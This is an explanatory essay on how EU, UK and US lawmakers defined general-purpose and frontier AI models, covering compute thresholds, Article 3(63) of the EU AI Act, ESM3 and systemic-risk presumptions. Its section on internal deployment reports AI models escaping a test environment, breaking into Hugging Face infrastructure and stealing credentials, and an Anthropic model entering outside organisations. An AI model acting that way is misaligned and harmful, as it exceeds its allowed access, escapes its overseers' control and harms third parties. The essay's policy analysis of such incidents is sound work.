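# Legal definitions of frontier and general-purpose AI models: what fixing the terms gained and what it cost

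## The loose terms, training compute, and what it means to fix a meaning

Between 2023 and 2026, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York wrote legal definitions for the most capable artificial intelligence models. They started from the terms "foundation model", "general-purpose AI" and "frontier AI", which researchers, companies and officials already used loosely, often as if they meant the same thing. This did no harm for most purposes, but a law needs more precise terms because its definitions determine which companies take on duties. The lawmakers mostly defined the categories by the amount of computation used to make a model.

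A model, in this sense, is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. To train it, a developer feeds it data and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. For a language model, the data is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the basic task is to predict the next token. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind.

### Three definitions and one imagined model

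*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), a long survey from Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model "trained on broad data" that "can be adapted (e.g., fine-tuned) to a wide range of downstream tasks". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The Stanford group considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it did not convey what they thought was distinctive about these models, which is that they are unfinished and serve as a base for other people to build on. The definition does not mention danger or how a model compares with its rivals.

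Two years later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used "frontier AI" for a smaller group, the highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples included helping a non-expert make a new chemical or biological weapon, and escaping human control through deception. Many of the precautions it proposed apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, so the definition had to cover models that "could" be dangerous, not only those with proven dangers.

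The British government needed a definition that autumn for a meeting of about 100 people at Bletchley Park. Its introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed" what the best models of the day could do. This test is relative to other models. Harm is not part of the test, although worry about harm was the reason for the meeting.

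The developer of Heron, a hypothetical model, trains it on ten trillion tokens of text and code, and customers adapt it for legal drafting, tutoring and customer support. Several rivals have released better models in the past year. But a patient tester discovers that Heron will guide someone with no chemistry background through designing and synthesizing a new nerve agent.

Heron is a foundation model regardless of what its rivals do. It is also frontier AI as Anderljung and colleagues defined it, but not as the British government did, because it trails the leading models. If its rivals withdrew their models, Heron would meet the British definition without any change to its parameters. If governments found a good defence against the nerve agent, Heron might no longer count as frontier AI under the other definition, because Anderljung and colleagues expected better social defences to move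 their boundary.

The disagreement extended to real models. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the same summit, named the models underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as the main examples of frontier AI at the time. A few months earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had written that no deployed foundation model yet appeared to have capabilities as dangerous as the ones they meant. On that evidence, the government's main examples were probably not frontier AI in the earlier sense.

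The two papers were closer on narrow systems. The discussion paper left out AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the image generator DALL·E 3. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted regulation might better suit a system built to find toxic molecules. The summit's organisers still kept a few narrow systems with dangerous capabilities on the agenda.

Readers at the time could easily miss the difference. The Gradient Institute's *AI Safety Summit Policy Recommendations* combined the two definitions, so that a model counted as frontier AI only if it matched the best models and was also potentially dangerous. This third category is narrower than either of the other two, and Heron falls outside it.

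Anderljung and colleagues wrote that their definition was not precise enough for regulation. They also pointed out that it was circular, because someone has to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before anyone can tell whether the rules on dangerous models apply to it. Some of them preferred to define frontier development as work that extends what AI can do, which a regulator might identify by looking for models that use more computation than any already deployed. As a group, they suggested starting with models that use a very large amount of computation, and said the scope should later take account of other features.

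### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Multiplying speed by time gives the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. In a week it can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Ten thousand of these chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, and longer in practice, because chips run below their rated speed in real training.

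Nobody has to watch the chips to get a figure. For most language models a simple estimate will do:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, show where the 6 comes from. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, or 4 operations. Each token therefore costs about 6 operations per parameter. If Heron has 200 billion parameters, its ten trillion tokens bring the total to 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just over the line in the EU's AI Act and well short of the one in the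 California and New York laws.

The estimate leaves out some computation. Kaplan and colleagues dropped a term that grows with the length of text the model processes at once, because it was small for the models they studied. They also excluded the parameters that translate tokens into numbers and back, whereas a later and equally influential study, Chinchilla, counted every parameter, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) treats the choice as a source of systematic error for small models. The choice hardly matters for a model as large as Heron. The formula also covers only a single training run, which is a harder problem for a lawyer because a developer may do much other computing before and after it.

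Training compute is taken as a sign of what a model can do because models trained with more of it tend to predict text better, and models that predict text better also tend to do better at examinations, programming and much else. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. With the other ingredients in proportion, loss varies as compute to the power of about −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts it by about 11 percent. This relation held over eight orders of magnitude. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined the link between compute and capability in 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Allowing for release date and developer,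 ten times the compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50 percent to about 69. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. Across all 809 models it explained only 32 percent of the variation, and two models from one company could differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they used compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) expresses the pattern as a formula. Within a family of models built with the same recipe, capability equals k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is a constant and b reflects how good the recipe is. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raises capability by the same amount. But b rises as methods improve, so a fixed amount of compute produces more capability every year. The formula also describes general capability, not specific abilities, and the British discussion paper warned that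 nobody could reliably predict which new abilities a larger training run would bring.

Compute is a proxy, an easy measurement used in place of a hard one. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal category or duty applies. Heim and Koessler support such thresholds but call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They would use it as a first filter, then test the models it catches more closely. They also note that the compute used in large training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, it would grow from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about twenty months.

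### Rules, standards and open texture

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of legal test, rules and standards. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule in advance, usually as a number. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, and drivers can check whether they are complying by looking at the speedometer. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and a court decides afterwards what it required, given the rain and the traffic. A compute threshold is a rule, while "could possess dangerous capabilities" and the phrase "significant generality" in the EU's AI Act are standards.

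A numerical rule fits its purpose only roughly, so it produces two predictable kinds of error. It is over-inclusive when it catches cases outside its purpose, such as a driver doing 110 on an empty motorway at dawn, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within its purpose, such as a driver doing 95 in fog. A standard can in principle get both drivers right, but neither can know for certain beforehand how it will apply to them.

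Even a rule uses words whose limits nobody has fully defined. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this open texture, adapting a phrase of Friedrich Waismann's. Hart's example in *The Concept of Law* (1961) was a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but its drafters may never have considered whether it covers a child's electric toy car, and the word "vehicle" doesn't settle the question. Hart saw this partly as an advantage, since it lets officials interpret a rule sensibly in cases its drafters could not have foreseen.

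A law that defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations sets a precise threshold, but leaves the word "model" open to interpretation. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, screened 896 academic papers, and found no clear and consistent definition of "AI model" or of the boundary between a model and the larger system around it.

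Loose terms matter little in conversation. Two people at a summit who mean different things by "frontier AI" can ask each other, and their confusion has no legal consequences, but people subject to a law cannot ask what its terms mean. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the chapter on open texture in *The Concept of Law*, Hart argued that law has to speak mostly of classes of people, acts and things, and that it succeeds only if a great many people can recognise for themselves what belongs to a class. A company planning a training run has to know whether the run will bring it new duties, and an official who wants to penalise the company has to show that it had those duties. Sun and colleagues describe a case in China in which the developers of a chat application, AlienChat, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developer of the system, not the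 developer of the underlying model, so criminal liability depended on a boundary between system and model that the technical literature had not settled.

Drawing on earlier work, Anderljung and colleagues argued that a legal definition of frontier AI should be precise, understandable to non-experts, easy to apply, flexible enough to accommodate technical progress, and neither over- nor under-inclusive. They added that developers should be able to tell before training whether a planned model will be covered. This favours definitions based on the training process, such as the data and compute used, over those based on the finished model. A FLOP threshold does well on most of these criteria but badly on flexibility, and whether it covers too many or too few models depends on how closely danger tracks compute. They found none of the candidate definitions fully satisfactory.

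### Closure and boundary objects

Sociologists of technology have studied how arguments of this kind end. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) used the history of the bicycle to illustrate interpretive flexibility (in their spelling, "interpretative"), the condition of an artefact that different groups understand in different ways. Racing cyclists saw the high-wheeled bicycle of the nineteenth century as fast, while women and older men saw it as a machine they were likely to fall off. The groups disagreed about what a bicycle was for and which of its features were defects, so they had no agreed object to rate. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later account of the approach, concludes that design is an open process.

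Closure is the point at which the groups in such a dispute stop disagreeing about what the thing is. Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, says this process took nineteen years for the "safety" bicycle, which had low wheels, a diamond frame, a rear chain drive and air tyres. After that, people took it for granted that a bicycle had those features. According to *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes on the case, Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, since it was ugly and hard to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not mind vibration. Sporting cyclists accepted the tyre once it turned out to be faster. Pinch and Bijker called this closure by redefinition of the problem, because the tyre was accepted as the solution to a different problem from the one Dunlop had meant it to solve. They also described rhetorical closure,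 in which someone announces that the problem is solved and the relevant groups believe it, whether or not anything has changed.

People can sometimes work together without settling a dispute over meaning. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early decades of a zoology museum at Berkeley, where professional biologists depended on amateur collectors, hired hands, university administrators and a wealthy patron. These people wanted different things from a specimen or a map of California, yet they worked together for decades without resolving the difference. Star and Griesemer called such shared things boundary objects, which are "plastic enough" to suit each party's needs and "robust enough" to stay recognisable to all of them. A boundary object is loosely structured in common use and becomes tightly structured when one group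 uses it for its own work. Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, later complained that readers had noticed only the looseness and missed the movement back and forth between the vague shared version and the exact local ones.

"Frontier AI" fits the description of a boundary object fairly well in 2023. Ministers, companies and campaigners could attend one summit under the term while each used a stricter version in their own work. It is less clear whether they knew that their versions differed. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), which is about psychological vocabulary in AI governance, distinguishes real boundary objects, which the parties know they read differently, from counterfeit ones, which each party believes the others read the same way. The evidence from 2023 is mixed. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately avoided the phrase "general-purpose AI" so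 that nobody would confuse their category with the one in the EU's draft law, which suggests that they knew the two differed, but the Gradient Institute's merged definition suggests that others did not.

A statute takes one of the exact local definitions of a loose term and makes it binding on everybody. This does not necessarily settle the term's meaning, because people can comply with a definition they think is mistaken. In November 2026, *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) still found no single agreed definition of "frontier AI". But a statutory definition changes what the term can be used for. When lawmakers replaced a loose term with a number, who gained from the precision, and what did they gain? How much did lawmakers give up of the flexibility that had let people with different aims use the same term, and let its meaning keep pace with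 the technology?

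## General-purpose AI model: the EU definition and its hard cases

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its basic category for models is the "general-purpose AI model". A model belongs to this category because it can do many things, regardless of how dangerous it is or how it compares with rival models. A company that puts such a model on the European market has to document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

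### Four texts and three terms

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no category for general-purpose AI models. As Tech Policy Press describes it, the proposal regulated AI by the risks of its use, so software for screening job applicants would face strict duties but a spam filter would not. This approach poorly suited a model with no particular use, because the developer could truthfully say it did not know what customers would do with the model. The duties then fell on whichever customer turned the model into an applicant screener, although that customer had not trained it and probably could not inspect it.

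The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, added the term "general purpose AI system" in its December 2022 text. A system qualified if its provider intended it to perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, translation or question answering. This moved some responsibility back to the original developer, but only for systems that might be put to a high-risk use, and a provider could avoid the duties by excluding all such uses, in good faith, in its instructions. The category was also so wide that it included ordinary speech recognisers.

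ChatGPT came out a week before the Council adopted that text. By June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its own position, attention had shifted to the models underneath such products, and Parliament introduced the term "foundation model". Its definition closely followed Stanford's in referring to broad training data, generality of output, and adaptability to a wide range of tasks. Parliament's text attached duties to the model instead of the finished system, regardless of how the model was later used.

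In the December 2023 agreement, the negotiators settled on "general-purpose AI model", taking "model" from Parliament's term and "general-purpose" from the Council's. They dropped the requirements that the model be trained on broad data and that its developer design it for generality. The final text defines the model by what it can do, whatever its developer intended. It also keeps part of the Stanford group's idea of an unfinished base, by separately requiring that others can build the model into their own products.

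### Article 3(63) piece by piece

The definition, in Article 3(63), opens with "an AI model". The Act defines "AI system" but not "AI model", as Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The definition covers models "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means learning from raw data without human labels, for instance by predicting the next token. The word "including" introduces this kind of training as an example, so a model trained in another way can still qualify.

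The two conditions that matter most are that the model "displays significant generality" and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". These conditions apply "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", whether as a download, a physical copy or a paid online service. Others must also be able to integrate the model into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". This requirement rarely excludes anything, although Burden and colleagues mention that a developer might use cryptography to tie a capable model to a single device, such as one robot. The definition leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

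Readers can look for help with the vague words in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles but not to override them. Recital 97 mostly repeats the definition. Under the more concrete recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, should count as significantly general. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they flexibly produce text, audio, images or video. Since recital 98 is about size and training and recital 99 is about the kind of output, a model can satisfy one without the other.

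This is a standard in the lawyer's sense. Two officials could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its generality is significant, because nothing in the article fixes how many tasks make a wide range or how well a model must perform them. Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, is an easy case because its customers already use it for legal drafting, tutoring and support. But the developer of a smaller or more unusual model would have to guess whether it meets the definition.

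### A number for generality

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) adopted an "indicative criterion" under which a model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. The Commission wrote that it chose this approach because it could not feasibly list the capabilities and tasks that make a model general, and because the many companies checking their own status needed conditions that were easy to apply.

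The figure is a translation of recital 98. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with one billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes

6 × 10^9 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^22 FLOP

which is just short of 10^23. The recital's "large amount of data" does a great deal of work in this calculation. A billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, a large amount by the standards of 2020, comes out at 1.8 × 10^21, more than fifty times below the line.

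The Commission supported its figure with eight unnamed models of around a billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. Two of them show that the figure matches recital 98 only loosely. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so the recital seems to cover it easily, but it falls below the threshold. The other has 600 million parameters, fewer than the recital mentions, but exceeds the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

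The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), and the law firm expected the higher final figure to cover fewer models. At 10^22, a billion-parameter model would have reached the threshold after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The Commission explained in a footnote that several of the smaller models behind the draft figure came from academic groups and research non-profits, which had trained them only for research, and that it judged them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. That reason concerns who trained the models and why, and has no bearing on how general they are. The Act also had another way to exclude such groups, since a model is legally placed on the market only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

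For the second part of the test, the Commission reasoned that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It admitted that image and video generators usually do less, but included them because they can make so many different pictures.

The two-part test allows exceptions in both directions. Under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, a model that meets the criterion but "exceptionally" lacks generality is not a general-purpose model, and one that misses the criterion but exceptionally has generality is. The numerical rule therefore supplements the Act's standard of generality without replacing it. A developer whose model meets the criterion can expect to have to explain why the model is narrow, while a developer whose model misses it can usually assume the model isn't covered. The guidelines are not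 binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces these duties and has announced that it will follow its own interpretation. The Commission's public summary, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), omits the word "indicative" and presents the two-part test as the definition. A small developer who reads only the summary would mistake the numerical threshold for a firm rule.

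### The Commission's own examples

The guidelines include ten worked examples, only one of which the Commission places inside the category.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Indicative criterion | Commission's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model trained on broad internet text | 10^24 | General-purpose | Likely general-purpose |
| Text model with a narrow range of tasks | 10^22 | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose |
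| Speech transcription | 10^24 | General-purpose | Not, if narrow |
| Speech from text | 10^24 | General-purpose | Not, if narrow |
| Music from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | General-purpose | Not, if narrow |
| Sound effects, with some poor speech | 10^24 | General-purpose | Not, if narrow |
| Increasing image resolution | 10^24 | General-purpose | Not, if narrow |
| Filling in damaged images | 10^24 | General-purpose | Not, if narrow |
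| Chess or video games | 10^24 | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Weather or physical systems | 10^24 | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose |

In six of the ten cases, the European Commission reaches the opposite conclusion from the one its criterion suggests. It presumably chose awkward cases on purpose, so this doesn't show how often the criterion fails in practice. Still, all six exceptions run in the same direction, and the Commission gives no example of a small model that is general despite its low compute. The Commission also seems to have misapplied the criterion to the two image tools. The criterion requires a model to generate images from text, but a model that sharpens a photograph starts from the photograph.

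The transcription model meets the criterion because its output is text, and the music model because sung lyrics count as speech. Both leave the category only if the set of tasks they can competently perform is narrow. That condition is hard to apply because a model that transcribes ninety languages in courtrooms, hospitals and call centres performs one task or several hundred, depending on how finely someone counts. Burden and colleagues point out in a footnote that whoever decides what a task is has also largely decided what a wide range is. In 2022 the Council listed speech recognition among the functions that made a system general-purpose, but in 2025 the Commission used it as an example of a narrow set of tasks.

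### ESM3, a general model of proteins

ESM3 is harder to classify. It is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale, trained much like a language model, by filling in missing parts. A user supplies a fragment of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional shape or keywords about its function, and the model predicts the rest. Scientists use it to design new proteins, predict structures and work out what existing proteins do. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Act probably does not cover it at present.

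They want ESM3 covered because of the risk of biological weapons. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They base this on the model's documentation, not on experiments, and acknowledge that other researchers think today's biological tools add little risk. Whoever is right, the Act's duties to assess and reduce such risks apply only to a class of general-purpose models, so they don't cover a model that is not general-purpose, however dangerous it is.

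The Act's text can support either answer on whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model. The smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision, which fits recital 98. Other software can build on it, and it performs varied tasks within biology. But recital 99 is about text, audio, images and video, and the Act does not settle whether generality within one field is enough. The Commission's guidelines point towards exclusion, because ESM3 produces no human language and resembles the Commission's out-of-scope example of a model for physical systems. Qureshi and colleagues add that if a model that sings lyrics is not general, a model with no human language plainly cannot be. This argument is weaker than the others, because the Commission excluded the music model for doing one narrow thing, whereas the range of ESM3's tasks is in dispute. Under paragraph 20 of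 the guidelines, a model that misses their criterion can still be general-purpose.

Qureshi and colleagues put the training compute of the smallest ESM3 at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, but that figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. For the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report, the usual formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The developer would have had to run through the data some 165 times to reach their figure. The difference matters because the smallest version is the one that anybody can download, and the one Qureshi and colleagues worry about most. The largest version fails only the language part of the Commission's test, while the smallest seems to fail the compute part as well.

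This affects the remedies they propose. They want the Commission to designate ESM3 under a broad reading of Article 3(63) and to revise the guidelines, for example by deleting the language requirement. Deleting it would cover the large version, which is available only through the company's filtered service, but probably not the openly downloadable one. They also suggest a test for breadth within a specialised field, which could cover both. Their other proposals are to use different laws, such as export controls, and to amend the Act so that the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it is not general-purpose, though an amendment would be slow. These proposals would regulate the danger directly, much as Anderljung and colleagues suggested for narrow systems in 2023.

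### Measuring generality directly

If compute is a poor stand-in for generality, an obvious alternative is to test for generality itself. Burden and colleagues worked out how a regulator might do it. Starting from a list of 14 cognitive abilities that draws on theories of human intelligence, they picked four as most relevant to the legal definition:

- attention and search, which means finding the relevant items in a mass of information;
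- comprehension and compositional expression, which covers understanding and producing ideas in language or another medium;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, or generalising from examples and instructions;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They accept that others might reasonably choose differently. For example, they left out physical movement, which is on the longer list, because a model can do a great deal of intellectual work without it.

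The scoring uses ADeLe, a set of more than 16,000 test questions. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much each question demands of each ability, such as searching or arithmetic. The evaluators then give the questions to the model under test and score one ability at a time. To test its reasoning at level 3, they set aside every question that demands more than level 3 of any other ability, so that a failure probably reflects weak reasoning. The model's score for an ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Burden and colleagues would eventually like to tie the levels to human performance, so that level 3 means a question that one person in 1,000 can answer. Doing this for level 5 would require testing about 100,000 people, so they suggest extrapolating instead.

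A regulator still has to turn several scores into a yes or a no. It could average them and set a pass mark, or require a pass in, say, three of the four areas. Burden and colleagues tried both approaches on 15 models. Different kinds of average generally gave scores less than 0.1 apart, but the choice of pass mark greatly changed how many models qualified. Between 3 and 3.5, many small and older models did, and at 4.5 only the very best did. They thought 4.0 matched what experts intuitively regard as general-purpose, though they left the decision to the authorities.

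Their average scores make 4.0 look less natural than that. OpenAI's o1 scored 5.33 and o1-mini 4.44. Two DeepSeek models trained on the outputs of a stronger model also passed, with 4.40 and 4.13, and the second has only 14 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, scored 3.73 and failed. They give GPT-4o as an example of a model that qualifies at 4.0, but its average in their results is 3.90. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which long ran the free version of ChatGPT, scored 2.30 and would fail at any threshold between 3 and 4. It would be odd for a law written largely in response to ChatGPT not to treat that model as general-purpose.

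One explanation is that the scores measure how difficult a question a model can answer, while Article 3(63) is mainly about range, and a model can be mediocre at very many things. The word "competently" means the definition requires some level of difficulty, but nobody has said how much. The method would not obviously help with ESM3 either, because it excludes models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks before testing them.

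Testing also has a practical disadvantage, because a developer can estimate compute before training begins but can only test a model once it exists. Test results depend on whether the model can use a calculator or web search, whether its training data included the questions, and whether its developer wants it to do well. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to prefer a low score. However, a footnote in the Commission's guidelines allows for the use of benchmarks later.

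### Models that never leave the company

A model that is plainly general can still be a hard case if only its developer's own organisation can use it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls this internal deployment and describes automated AI research as one of its most consequential uses.

The Act's duties fall on a "provider", someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time, for distribution or use in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity. A model that nobody outside the company can use seems to fall outside this definition, and Article 3(63) separately excludes models in research and development before they reach the market. Recital 97 has a narrower exemption for models used purely for a company's internal processes, provided those processes are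 not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Conversely, the European Commission's guidelines treat a model used internally as placed on the market if the process is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

The Commission interprets the definition as covering models before release if a company eventually sells them. It treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, and it expects developers of the most capable models to notify it before training is complete. This fits poorly with a definition that excludes models still in development, but it is more useful than the alternative, under which a company could run a powerful model internally for months before it legally counted as a model.

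The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). The models planted code in a dataset, used it to take over a machine and stole cloud credentials, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a research model of similar scale carried out most of the attack. OpenAI did not intend the research model for public use, and only a few of its staff had used it. An internal team had already seen models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation.

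The research model would easily pass any test of generality, since it is about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and works in language. Whether OpenAI had placed it on the market is much less clear. The best argument for saying so is that OpenAI's research produces the models it sells, so a model that does research might be essential to a product. But a few employees experimenting with a model is weak support for that claim, and the same reasoning would cover almost any research tool at an AI company. The Commission could also argue that a break-in affects people's rights, but its own example concerns the process for which the company uses the model, and OpenAI was using this one to run a test. The Act's general exemption for research and testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant this test to stay in a closed environment. On the current text, OpenAI has the better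 case that it had not placed the research model, taken alone, on the market.

Others read the Act more broadly. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. Kwon and Casper (2026) compare frontier AI rules enacted or proposed in 2025, including the Act, and list three gaps. The first is unclear scope, which can let internal systems escape regulation.

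The Commission has begun to test the point. Its power to demand information and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the break-in, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the EU's recent package of amendments to the Act did not change that date. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI, along with Anthropic, one of whose models had got into three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers quoted in the same coverage argue that, because of the research exemption, the Act does not cover testing.

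Herbosch thinks OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that companies may not have to report future ones. The difference may be that this break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was on the European market, the Commission can treat the evaluation as part of the model's lifecycle and hold OpenAI to its duties during the evaluation. If the research model had acted alone, the damage to Hugging Face could have been much the same, but the Commission would first have had to show that the research model was on the market.

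## Systemic risk: the EU's capability standard and its 10^25 presumption

Any duty OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in depended on a class within the EU's general-purpose category, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (systemic-risk model). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties add to the ordinary ones for general-purpose models and apply even to open-source releases. Whether a model belongs to the class depends on a capability standard and a numerical threshold.

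### From capability to classification

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced general-purpose AI models can do. The British government had used the same words to define frontier AI at Bletchley Park. Under both definitions, a model qualifies by comparison with other models, whether or not it is dangerous.

Harm enters with Article 3(65), which defines a systemic risk by three features:

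- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning that it can spread through the products other companies build on the models.

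Article 51(1) classifies a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. Point (a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, as measured with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Point (b) covers models whose capabilities or impact the Commission decides are equivalent to those in point (a).

Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text in force on 27 July 2026, still gives this figure. A developer may try to rebut the presumption, so the threshold determines which developers have to come forward with evidence and is not, strictly speaking, part of the definition of a systemic-risk model.

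### A moving standard and a fixed number

The models that were most advanced when the Act entered into force in August 2024 have long since been surpassed, but the threshold has not changed. The European Commission says in its guidelines that it expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to rise over time.

If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, as they had since 2010, they grew about 25-fold between August 2024 and December 2026. A model that only just crosses 10^25 is therefore much further behind the leaders than it would have been in August 2024, and the presumption covers more and more middling models. The presumption can also miss capable models, because better training methods let developers get more capability from less compute. But a model below the threshold can match the leaders only if the leaders' extra compute has gained them little. The Commission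 can change the threshold.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to the moving standard itself. They describe a "moving target problem": a model drops out of the class because a rival has released a better one, although the older model's risks and uses haven't changed. They add that when progress stalls and many models are about equally good, nobody can say which are the most advanced.

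The Commission's FAQ says that society may adapt to a given level of capability, which is a partial defence. Anderljung and colleagues expected something similar in 2023. But adaptation takes time, and a rival's new release does not speed it up. The fixed threshold reduces the problem somewhat, because an overtaken model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP still falls under the presumption.

### Notification and the way out

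The European Commission's *Article 52* page says that a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of it becoming known that the model will. Because developers allocate computing resources in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run begins. They should report the estimate to two significant figures and explain how they arrived at it. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep monitoring compute throughout the model's life. Heron's developer, planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would have to notify the Commission before it had finished training the model.

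In the notification, the developer can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its compute. To support this argument, the Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished, and strongly advises developers to add details such as the model's size, data and training techniques. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, which helps Heron because it is only 20 percent over.

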